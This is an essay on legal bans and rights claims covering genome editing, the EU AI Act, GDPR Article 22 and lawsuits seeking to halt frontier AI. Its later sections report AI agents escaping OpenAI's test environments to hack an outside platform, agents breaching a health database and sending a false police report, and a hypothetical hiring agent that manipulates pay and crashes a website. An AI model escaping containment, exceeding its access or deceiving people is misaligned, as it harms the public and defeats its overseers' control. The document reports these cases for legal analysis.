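The Council of Europe Parliamentary Assembly's *The use of new genetic technologies in human beings* (2017) noted that the technique had already led to births despite considerable uncertainty about its long-term effects. The 2022 clarifications do not mention mitochondria, and the Assembly's 2023 call for a total ban covered only nuclear DNA.

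Britain, which is not a party to the treaty, amended its Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 2008 to forbid clinics to implant embryos with altered nuclear or mitochondrial DNA. The same amendment let ministers make an exception, with Parliament's approval, for treatments that prevent serious mitochondrial disease. They did so in 2015, and the fertility regulator now licenses these treatments case by case. The ban on editing nuclear DNA stayed in place. A prohibition can thus give ministers a power to make exceptions that is narrow enough to allow one technique without allowing the others.

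### Models without a single purpose

The Commission's original AI Act proposal, which AGORA's *EU AI Act* dates to 21 April 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. A large language model fits this scheme poorly, because the same model can write a poem, rank CVs or help with a chemistry problem. Governments had begun to discuss general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but ChatGPT's success made the gap hard to ignore. During the negotiations that followed, legislators added separate duties for the companies that make these models.

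All such companies must document their models, give information to businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Some of these requirements are relaxed for open-source models. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

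The Act presumes that a model belongs to this second group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^25. The company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does pose such a risk.

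A fixed number like this goes out of date quickly. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, then in two years a model as capable as one at today's threshold will need only a quarter as much, and the presumption will not cover it. The number also accounts poorly for models that become more capable by reasoning for longer after training. Article 51(3) therefore requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

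The EU was also lucky with its timing. If ChatGPT had appeared two years later, legislators would have had to reopen a finished law.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

The EU had to reopen the AI Act in 2026. Early that year, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok caused global outrage by producing nude images of people without their consent, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*. The Act already banned harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, but the Commission concluded that neither ban applied, because systems that make such images do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour. Clarifying the existing bans therefore could not close the gap.

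The Commission's amending proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban on such systems. The Council added one on 13 March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and Parliament wanted one too. The two institutions reached a deal in May. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) records that Parliament approved the amendment by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and that the Council adopted it on 29 June. The ban has applied since 2 December. It could be passed so quickly because the amending bill was already under way, with an August deadline for the high-risk duties.

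The Act's review procedure was slower. The Commission must consider every year whether to change the list of bans or the list of high-risk uses. For its first review, it consulted the member states in May and June 2025, and most of those present saw no need for new bans. It also received 547 responses to a public consultation and searched a database of 3,791 reported AI incidents. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) identified the gap on intimate images. But the Commission sent the report to the Council on 20 May 2026, about two weeks after the negotiators, evidently prompted by a scandal, had agreed to close that gap.

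The new ban may need fewer amendments than the compute threshold because it describes a result instead of a method. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company may not sell a system that foreseeably produces such images without significant technical modification, unless the system has adequate safeguards. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so the standard should rise as filters improve. The disadvantage is uncertainty, because companies have to comply before the Commission's guidelines are final. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027.

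### What the Commission can change by itself

Adding or removing a ban takes legislation, but the Commission can add a high-risk use by delegated act. The use must fall within one of the eight areas the legislature set, such as employment or education, and be at least as risky as the uses already listed. Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, or within six if either extends the deadline. Either can also revoke the Commission's power, which runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

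Chatbots that offer emotional support show the limits of this power. One member state asked whether they should be high-risk when they do not count as medical devices. The European Commission replied that most of them fit none of the listed uses, and that it would monitor them. If they also fall outside all eight areas, only the legislature can add them. *Article 112* requires the Commission to review the eight areas by August 2028 and the whole Act by August 2029.

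Another member state suggested banning AI systems intended to develop malware that could harm critical infrastructure. The Commission thought existing EU law probably covered the danger, but marked the idea for further monitoring.

### An AI agent that hires

Article 22 of the GDPR has no comparable updating power, so its current wording has to be applied to AI agents. An agent is a system that plans a series of steps and carries them out with tools such as email and a web browser. Suppose a logistics company uses one to hire a warehouse manager. Over five days the agent advertises the job, reads 300 applications, interviews the best candidates by chat and negotiates pay. A human manager signs the final contract.

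| What the agent does | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| Rejects 240 people after reading their CVs | Yes |
| Leaves 30 people waiting and never answers them | Unclear |
| Offers a finalist €200 a month less because her messages suggest she will accept | Unclear |
| Shows the advertisement mostly to men | Probably not |
| Sends the finalists' details to the wrong company | No, but other GDPR rules do |
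| Crashes another company's website while searching for candidates | No |

The 240 rejections are ordinary automated decisions despite the manager's signature, because she never looked at those applications. The company might claim that automation was necessary, as the Austrian energy supplier did. But the argument is weaker for 300 applications than it was for 6,000 a month, because one person could review 300 in about four weeks at half an hour each. If an outside firm supplies the agent and the agent's ranking determines who is rejected, *SCHUFA* suggests that the firm may be making the decisions too.

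The safeguards fit less well. An applicant can ask for a human to reconsider, but by the time she does, the agent may have given the job to somebody else. She can also ask how the agent reached its decision. After *Dun & Bradstreet*, the company must describe the procedure the agent actually followed, which is difficult if the agent changed its criteria after the first 50 CVs and nobody kept a record.

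The unclear cases lack an obvious moment of decision. The 30 people who never hear back have lost their chance, but the agent has not refused them. Mike's argument that several small automated steps should count together would help them if courts accept it. The finalist would lose €2,400 a year, which is probably significant, but she can turn the offer down, and she is unlikely to learn what the agent offered anyone else.

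Article 22 has little or nothing to apply to in the last three rows. A woman who never saw the advertisement may have a discrimination claim, but it is hard to point to a decision about her that she could contest. When the website crashes, the harm does not come from a decision about any identified person. The same would be true if the agent disabled a hospital's network and thousands of patients suffered.

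Official bodies are trying to close some of these gaps by clarifying existing rules. *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft guidelines on Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. The guidelines recommend that a person with real authority to stop or reverse an agent's action review it before it has significant or irreversible effects. That would help the 240 applicants more than a review after the job has been filled. The guidelines would also limit each agent's access to what its task requires, which might have protected the website. But they expressly create no new rights or duties. In the EU, Ireland's Data Protection Commission disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (4 December 2026) that it had been talking to several global technology companies about agents.

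The AI Act classifies the hiring agent more easily, because recruitment is a high-risk use whatever the technology. But it has trouble with agents sold for general use. If the logistics company turns a general office assistant into a recruitment tool, the company can become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The original developer must normally help the company comply, unless the developer clearly specified that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. A small employer would then have to test and document software it did not build and may not understand.

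### Does easy updating make weakening easy?

Critics of flexible rules can point out that the amendment that banned nudification apps also postponed the high-risk duties. The European Parliament quotes both of its lead negotiators on the amendment. Arba Kokalari emphasised the delay, saying "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while Michael McNamara emphasised the ban, saying he was proud that Parliament had fought for it.

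The postponement is poor evidence against delegated powers, though, because the legislature made it by ordinary amendment and could amend Article 22 in the same way. The Commission had wanted discretion to start the high-risk duties early if standards were ready, but Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, according to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*.

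Legislators can also design a delegated power so that tightening the rules is easier than loosening them. The Commission may remove a use from the high-risk list only if it shows that the use is no longer high-risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. The 2026 amendment attached a similar condition to a new power to lift duties for products that other EU safety laws already cover. That condition depends on how well the Commission judges what counts as equivalent protection, and revoking the power later would not undo earlier uses of it.

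Rigid rules can also weaken without anyone voting to change them. If employers replace single refusals with long negotiations run by agents, Article 22 could protect fewer people each year, because it covers a procedure, the solely automated decision, and companies can change their procedures. Article 13 has mostly avoided this problem because it forbids a result, whichever editing tool produces it.

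The compute threshold needs regular updating more than any of these rules because it is only a rough proxy for danger. But the power to update it is easy to abuse. The Commission could raise the threshold to 10^26 by delegated act, and every model between the old and new limits would lose the presumption of systemic risk. The Act requires only that the threshold reflect the state of the art, and a Commission that wanted to help European developers could probably find experts to support the higher figure on that basis.

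## Can developers and users invoke rights against a ban?

People who want to use a forbidden technology can claim rights too. A scientist can appeal to freedom of research, a couple to reproductive freedom, and a company to free speech or the freedom to do business. Dworkin's comparison of rights to trumps is little help here, because both sides can claim rights.

If both rights are qualified, a court has to weigh them, usually with the proportionality test. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, for example, the CJEU left authorities and courts to weigh a customer's right to an explanation against a company's trade secrets. The outcome then depends partly on evidence about harms and benefits, which a rights-framed ban was meant to keep out of individual cases.

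### South Africa's 2024 guidelines

In May 2024, South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council issued research guidelines with a new section on heritable genome editing. A draft published for comment the year before had not mentioned the subject. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* (Thaldar, Soni and colleagues, 2025) defends the section's content but criticises how the council adopted it. The council had consulted research ethics committees but not geneticists or the wider public.

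The section allowed research only if it aimed to prevent serious genetic disorders or provide immunity against serious diseases. The benefits had to outweigh the risks, and embryo research needed the health minister's permission. Researchers also had to monitor the health of anyone born after an edit, so the council evidently thought such births might happen.

Few people noticed until September 2024. At a conference in Pretoria, Katie Hasson, who co-wrote the 2020 global survey, reported that no country explicitly permitted heritable editing. The Center for Genetics and Society's *South Africa Does Not Allow Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts that an audience member told her this was no longer true. Hasson, who works for the center, and Françoise Baylis published an article about the guidelines in October, and *Nature* covered them afterward.

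The council's chair, Penelope Engel-Hills, responded in November that neither the guidelines nor the National Health Act legalised heritable editing as therapy. She relied on section 57(1) of the act, which makes reproductive cloning punishable by a fine and up to five years in prison, according to Daily Maverick's *Ethics changes notwithstanding, creating genetically modified babies is still illegal in SA* (2024). In December, more than 115 people attended a meeting held by the country's human genetics society, where council members promised to revise the guidelines' section on heritable editing. Thaldar and his co-authors complain that none of the five panellists defended the section.

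By July 2025 the council had withdrawn the section. A short paragraph in its place says that the subject needs more national consultation.

### Does a ban on cloning cover editing?

Section 57(1) forbids people to manipulate genetic material, or to engage in any activity, such as splitting embryos, "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being". Thaldar, Soni and colleagues (2025) argue in a letter to a medical journal, *In defence of South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council guidelines*, that this phrase limits both prohibitions, because the act prints it on a separate line below them. On their reading, the section doesn't forbid editing, which produces a genetically unique child rather than a copy of an existing person. Without the limit, they add, the act would also forbid IVF and DNA sequencing.

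Their critics, Ramsay, Pepper and colleagues (2025), replied that formatting cannot decide whether a new practice is legal, and argued that the legislature clearly meant to prevent births after genetic manipulation. But the act dates from 2003, a few years after the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and Thaldar and colleagues see no sign that legislators were thinking of anything except cloning. They also point out that the 2020 survey recorded no relevant law in South Africa, although one of the critics, the bioethicist Jantina de Vries, contributed to that survey.

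The critics' better argument rests on the act's definition of reproductive cloning, "the manipulation of genetic material to achieve the reproduction of a human being". If "reproduction" means copying, the ban covers only cloning. If it means having a child, the ban covers an edited embryo in a pregnancy, but not DNA sequencing in a laboratory. The second reading might still cover some ordinary fertility treatment, though, and courts tend to read criminal offences narrowly.

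In the University of Cape Town's *Let's not move fast and break things* (2025), De Vries says that most South African legal scholars find the permissive reading unconvincing. No court has ruled on the point. In the university's *The Legal and Ethical Debate on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2024), she argues that only a case taken to the highest court can settle the question, and she suspects that Thaldar's group may be preparing one.

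### The constitutional argument

Even a clear ban would have to comply with South Africa's constitution. Thaldar and colleagues think an outright ban would already conflict with freedom of scientific research, which the constitution protects as part of freedom of expression. They argue that once editing is safe and effective, parents would also be entitled to use it under the rights to dignity and to health care, which expressly includes reproductive care.

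Two cases are the basis for the argument that the state must not block access to an effective treatment and must widen access over time. In one of them, decided in 2002, South Africa's Constitutional Court ruled against the government for restricting nevirapine, a drug that reduces mother-to-child transmission of HIV, to a few pilot sites.

In the second case, *Surrogacy Advisory Group v Minister of Health* (2022), the High Court of South Africa ruled that a ban on choosing an embryo's sex for non-medical reasons was unconstitutional. Thaldar, who was the applicant's counsel, and his co-authors take the ruling to mean that the state must stay morally neutral about reproductive technology. If so, parents could even edit embryos for intelligence or athletic ability, provided the editing was safe.

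The ruling gives developers and users less support than that. The High Court found violations of the right to make decisions about reproduction and the right to privacy, but its summary does not mention access to health care. The ban failed largely because the government had not justified it. The judge, who called sex selection "inherently sexist", gave ministers 12 months to replace the ban with conditions or to keep a ban and justify it adequately. The ministers did neither, so the ban lapsed.

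A government could say much more in defense of a ban on heritable editing. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) explains that a clinic can test only some of an edited embryo's cells, because testing all of them would destroy it. If the untested cells that later form the liver lack the edit, an edit against liver disease may fail.

Reproductive claims have also lost in South Africa. The High Court struck down a provision of the Children's Act because it kept some people from becoming parents through surrogacy, but the Constitutional Court upheld the provision in 2016, according to ACERWC's *AB & SURROGACY ADVISORY GROUP vs Minister of Social Development*. Medical Brief's *Surrogacy group fails in bid to declare regulations unconstitutional* reports that the group that won the sex-selection case later failed to overturn other fertility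 regulations.

Thaldar's group also appeals to public opinion. *The Not-So-Sacred Human Genome* (Thaldar, 2022) describes a study in which 30 South Africans discussed genome editing over three evenings. Asked to assume that it was safe and effective, most supported using it to prevent genetic disease and to give children immunity to tuberculosis and HIV. Critics object that nobody knows whether it will ever be safe. The participants also firmly opposed enhancement, which the constitutional argument would allow, so the study supports only part of the group's position.

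Tuberculosis and HIV make the argument more urgent in South Africa than in Europe. About 8.5 million South Africans live with HIV. But protecting a population by editing would require IVF on an enormous scale, and cheaper forms of prevention already exist.

At a national meeting in Pretoria in October 2026, Thaldar proposed treating heritable editing as a matter of reproductive autonomy, which would require the state to justify restricting it. Wits University reports that he and his colleague Sheetal Soni both called for a legislative process that does not presume a particular outcome. The meeting did not decide whether to permit heritable editing.

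### Reproductive freedom

The parents' best argument is consistency. In *Costa and Pavan v Italy* (2012), an Italian couple, both carriers of cystic fibrosis, wanted to screen their embryos. Italy forbade this but allowed them to abort an affected fetus. The European Court of Human Rights found the combination incoherent and ruled that the ban violated their right to respect for private and family life. A government that lets parents discard affected embryos might similarly struggle to justify a ban on repairing them.

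One answer is that screening chooses between embryos without changing them, while editing can introduce a new defect that another person has to live with. Even supporters of reproductive freedom accept this kind of limit. *Building a Progressive Reproductive Law in South Africa* (Thaldar, 2023) notes that the Constitutional Court's judges agreed in the 2016 case that harm to the prospective child can justify restricting parents' choices.

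The non-identity problem makes this limit harder to apply, but a later South African ruling treated the "prospective child" as an idea rather than a particular embryo. That might let a judge consider how a child's life would go without asking who would otherwise have been born.

On present evidence, the state has the stronger case because the risks to the child are unknown. If editing became as safe as ordinary IVF, the couple in which both partners have cystic fibrosis would have a strong claim. Parents who wanted a taller child would have a weaker one, although a court that protected reproductive choices regardless of motive might not distinguish between the two claims.

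### The right to benefit from science

The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, recognises everyone's right "to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications". It also requires states to respect the freedom needed for scientific research. These provisions protect patients as well as scientists, so a patient can object to a ban even if no researcher does.

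The argument is strongest against a ban meant to outlast the risks, such as the one the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe wants. Because of what other people might do with the technique, such a ban would deny a working treatment to a couple with no other way to have a healthy, genetically related child.

However, a right to the benefits of science does not include a right to every technique before it is shown to be beneficial. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, oppose heritable editing for at least ten years because they see little medical need for it and consider its safety unproven and its ethical problems unresolved. The covenant also lets states limit the right by law to promote the general welfare. A state could, as Britain does, allow laboratory research on edited embryos but forbid using them to start a pregnancy. Scientists could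 then still collect the evidence needed to challenge the ban.

### Business freedom in the EU

Companies can invoke Article 16 of the EU Charter, which recognises the freedom to conduct a business "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". This wording offers weak protection, because the law a company wants to challenge is part of the law that defines its freedom.

In *Sky Österreich* (2013), a broadcaster with exclusive football rights objected to an EU rule that let its competitors show short news extracts almost for free. The CJEU upheld the rule. It held that public authorities may limit business freedom in many ways in the public interest, and gave priority to the public's access to information.

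Companies do sometimes win, as in *Scarlet Extended* (2011). A Belgian music rights society wanted an internet provider to filter all its customers' traffic, indefinitely and at the provider's expense. The CJEU ruled this out because it would seriously infringe the provider's business freedom. The court also relied on the customers' rights to data protection and information, which helped the company's case.

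If an AI company challenged one of the bans in Article 5 of the AI Act, a court would probably apply the reasoning in *Sky Österreich*. A firm that sells software for reading employees' emotions loses one use of its product, while the employees can appeal to privacy and dignity. The firm's best chance would be to show that a milder rule would protect the employees equally well.

### Free speech and the "right to compute"

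American companies and users can invoke the First Amendment, which protects free speech against federal and state law. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the government must normally show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Courts uphold few laws under this test, which is called strict scrutiny.

Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement with an AI-generated voice, challenged California's 2024 law against deceptive election deepfakes in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The law allowed labeled parody, but the required label would have filled his whole screen. A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down on First Amendment grounds in August 2025. That month he also ruled against a related law requiring large platforms to remove or label such material, this time because it conflicted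 with a federal statute on platforms' liability.

It is less clear whether a chatbot's own output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed and declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. If other courts agree, developers could defend their products by invoking their users' rights.

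Montana's Right to Compute Act, which the governor signed in April 2025, protects people's ability to own or use "computational resources for lawful purposes". Government restrictions on that ability must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". The act extends something like strict scrutiny to rules that have nothing to do with speech, such as a limit on the size of a private computing cluster.

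The act still allows some regulation of AI. It lists interests that count as compelling, including preventing fraud and protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and it requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI to have a risk management policy.

Montana's law has two further weaknesses. It protects only "lawful purposes", so a legislature that bans a use of AI can argue that the use is no longer lawful. It is also an ordinary statute, so Montana's legislature can repeal it or make an exception in a later law, and it cannot override a federal ban. It is therefore most useful against cities and state agencies. No court appears to have struck down an AI rule under it.

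### When does a counter-right defeat a ban?

A ban's absolute wording can be decisive against rights claims only if the ban also has high legal rank. In *Gäfgen v Germany* (2010), police had threatened a kidnapper with severe pain to try to save the boy he had taken. The European Court of Human Rights held that the threat violated the ban on torture and inhuman treatment, and that even the aim of saving a child's life could not justify it. Similarly, a clinic that invoked the freedom to conduct a business under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights would face the same Charter's ban on reproductive cloning, which is worded without exceptions.

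In an ordinary law or regulation, absolute wording can make a ban easier to defeat. South Africa's sex-selection ban had an exception only for serious genetic disease, and ministers could not explain why allowing sex selection under conditions would not have been enough. A total ban on heritable editing would raise the same question if safety improved. Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention would not necessarily protect such a ban, because in some countries the constitution ranks above treaties, so a national court could give priority to a constitutional right.

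A ban with exceptions protects people less but gives challengers fewer grounds to attack it. The EU's ban on AI systems that make intimate images exempts images made with consent, so a company cannot argue that the ban stops adults from making such images of themselves. California's deepfake law also had an exception, but the exception was so burdensome that it did little to protect the law from challenge.

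A ban without constitutional status can still survive if the government can link it to a right that has that status and produce evidence that milder measures would fail. The government needs to have this evidence ready when the case begins. South Africa's health ministry lost the sex-selection case mostly on preliminary objections and a thin defence, so the court never had to decide whether a well-argued ban would have been constitutional.

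## Could a rights-framed prohibition stop the development of dangerous AI?

Article 22 protects people who can point to something that happened to them, such as a refused loan. Advanced AI could do harm on a larger scale, such as by helping terrorists make a biological weapon or by pursuing its goals when nobody can stop it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls a system catastrophically dangerous if it could cause such harm directly, if it could substantially help to build another system that would, or if somebody could modify it to do either. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt AI development.

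Compensation would be worth little after a catastrophe. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic told investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). A useful rule must therefore work before the harm occurs, and probably before a company releases the system. The complaint describes how, in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped the supposedly protected environments where OpenAI was running them and hacked an outside online platform, which OpenAI discovered days later.

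### The duty to protect life

The European Convention on Human Rights requires governments to protect people's lives by law, including from dangerous industries. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned the authorities about the gas. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated the right to life. It held that governments must regulate dangerous activities, public or private, and that the rules must cover licensing and supervision.

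In theory, this principle fits advanced AI fairly well. The heads of several AI companies have warned of the danger in public, so a government could hardly claim that nobody had warned it. But experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is, whereas everyone agreed that methane explodes, and the court usually leaves governments a lot of freedom in handling disputed risks.

It is also unclear who could sue. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four of its members argued that Switzerland's weak climate policy endangered them during heatwaves. The court rejected the four women's own complaints. It held that a person counts as a victim of climate change only if they are intensely exposed to its effects and have a pressing need for individual protection, a threshold it called "especially high". It wanted to prevent people from suing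 merely because a danger affects the whole population.

The association won, however. The court let it sue on behalf of its members and found that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, partly because the country had not set a quantified limit on its remaining emissions. The court did not decide whether the right to life also applied, and it left the choice of measures to Switzerland.

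An individual who complained about advanced AI would probably fail the victim test, because they would be no more exposed to the danger than anyone else. An association might do better. But the judges gave the Swiss women's association standing because of special features of climate change, including the burden on future generations, so they might not do the same for AI. The Swiss women could also rely on decades of reports by the UN's climate panel and on targets that Switzerland had set for itself, while no comparable evidence or targets exist for AI.

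Even a successful case would only oblige a European government to regulate what happens in its own territory. On the same day it decided *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the court ruled in *Duarte Agostinho* that young people in Portugal could not bring a climate case against 32 other countries. The United States and China, where companies build most of the leading AI models, are not parties to the convention.

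### What the AI convention asks of governments

In September 2024 the Council of Europe (2024) opened a treaty on AI and human rights for signature. Article 16 requires each party to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on "certain uses" of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but a party that makes the assessment and decides against a ban has still complied.

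The convention also largely leaves out the stage at which companies create dangerous systems. It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. A test from which an agent could escape and hack a hospital would presumably meet that condition. The convention excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

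Despite its name, the convention is partly risk-based. Governments must adjust their measures to how severe and likely the harm is. People whose rights an AI system violates should have effective remedies, but only to the extent that a country's other international obligations require them.

The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from members of the Council of Europe, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in October 2026, among them Britain, Japan and the United States. Only the EU had ratified it, in May 2026, and the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, so ratification adds little to what European companies must already do.

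### The argument from autonomous weapons

Opponents of autonomous weapons have tried to use a right to stop a technology before armies adopt it widely. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked governments to suspend the development of lethal robots. He based part of his case on dignity, arguing that a machine cannot understand what a human life is worth or choose to spare it, as a person can. If a machine selects and kills someone, nobody has considered whether that particular person should die. Greater accuracy would not answer this objection, just as better software would not have satisfied the French senators who wanted judgments to remain "essentially human".

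Critics reply that killing someone with an artillery shell is no more respectful than killing them with a robot. They argue that if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, a ban would sacrifice people who also have a right to life in order to spare others from being killed by a machine.

In 2018, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a major human rights treaty, issued a general comment on the right to life. In it, the committee wrote that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons unless it has been established that their use conforms with that right. This is probably the best precedent for a right against dangerous AI, because it applies to development and requires compliance to be shown first. However, the comment does not bind governments.

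Talks on a treaty for autonomous weapons have moved slowly despite general support. Governments have discussed the weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where they decide by consensus, so one military power can block an agreement. In 2023 they gave their expert group until the convention's 2026 review conference to agree on the elements of an instrument, without saying whether it would be binding. By the end of 2025 the group had a draft text but no treaty. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

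Heyns's argument is hard to apply to training a large AI model, because a company that trains one is not deciding whether any particular person should die. One could argue instead that humanity loses its dignity if it hands control of its future to machines. Van Beers defended the germline ban with a similar idea of collective dignity. Both arguments are weak in court, where somebody has to be the claimant.

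### The lawsuit against frontier development

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices.

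EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the court order the nonprofits want. The order would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of filing, and from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable systems on their own.

The complaint cites past incidents and warnings from the companies' own leaders. AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs say the companies have no realistic plan to prevent further harm.

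They did not invoke a right to life because American law offers little support for such a claim. The US Constitution mostly restricts governments, not companies, and it does not generally require governments to protect people from each other. In *DeShaney v Winnebago County* (1989), officials had left a small boy with a violent father, who beat him until he had permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the officials had not violated the boy's constitutional rights. California's constitution lists "safety" among people's inalienable rights, but courts there have not developed that right in the way they have developed the right to privacy, which they enforce against private organisations.

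The Unfair Competition Law avoids these problems. It applies directly to businesses, and a judge can forbid a practice that a company only proposes to engage in. Private plaintiffs cannot claim damages under it, but these plaintiffs want a court order.

The nonprofits still have to show that they lost money or property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the harms that AI threatens. California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna. The nonprofits may therefore get a hearing on the possible end of humanity because their staff had to rearrange their work. Absurd as this sounds, it solves the problem that defeated the four Swiss women's complaints.

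A right does appear in the suit indirectly. The plaintiffs accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, which American courts traditionally define as an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public, such as blocking a road or polluting a river. An individual can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it injured them differently from the rest of the public, so nuisance law has its own victim test. The nonprofits presumably hope to avoid that test by treating the nuisance as an unfair business practice.

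Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post based on the complaint, lists five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful, including developing superintelligence, letting AI systems improve themselves recursively, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. No statute forbids the first two by name, so a judge would have to extend general words such as "unfair" to cover an entire field of research. The judge would also have to decide when one model is more capable than another. If a new model writes better code but makes more mistakes in biology, it is not obvious whether that model would violate the order.

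State governments are using similar laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for unfair practices, public nuisance and breach of its duty of care, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in November, according to Claims Journal. It also reports that, after the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The lawsuit may have contributed to that decision even without a ruling.

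Companies that slow down voluntarily also face legal risk. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A law requiring them all to slow down would remove that risk.

### Licences, compute caps and treaties

Most proposals for stopping dangerous AI do not give individuals a right. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three major ones that were before the US Congress at the start of December 2026. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators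 inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

None of these is law, and bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors may have better prospects after that, because the Democrats won control of Congress in November and have stressed the need to regulate AI. For now, the federal government relies largely on promises. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord in September that asks companies to commission outside safety checks, but EconoTimes notes that it includes no penalties.

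Approval before release would come too late to prevent some dangers. OpenAI's agents caused damage in July without anyone deciding to release them, and a system that can speed up AI research is valuable to its developer even if no customer ever uses it.

Barnett wants to intervene earlier, through an international agreement that would ban training any model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Governments would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips and check on each other. They would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Companies could keep running existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

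The research restrictions are controversial, but a rough calculation shows why Barnett includes them. Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations and a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 1.3 × 10^22 a year. About 8,000 chips would then reach the cap in a year. Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability by an estimated factor of 3 to 60 a year. After two years at the low rate, about 880 chips could train an equally capable model in a year. At the high rate, two or three chips could do it, too few for any inspector to find.

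Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare an eventual global halt with three alternatives: a US government project to build advanced AI first, continued light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. They consider only the halt acceptably safe, but admit that it would be difficult to carry out, would delay AI's benefits and would not be a complete strategy. Even with a halt, they rate the risk of something like a permanent authoritarian regime as medium. Their preference depends on their belief that superintelligent AI would kill everyone by default, a claim many researchers reject.

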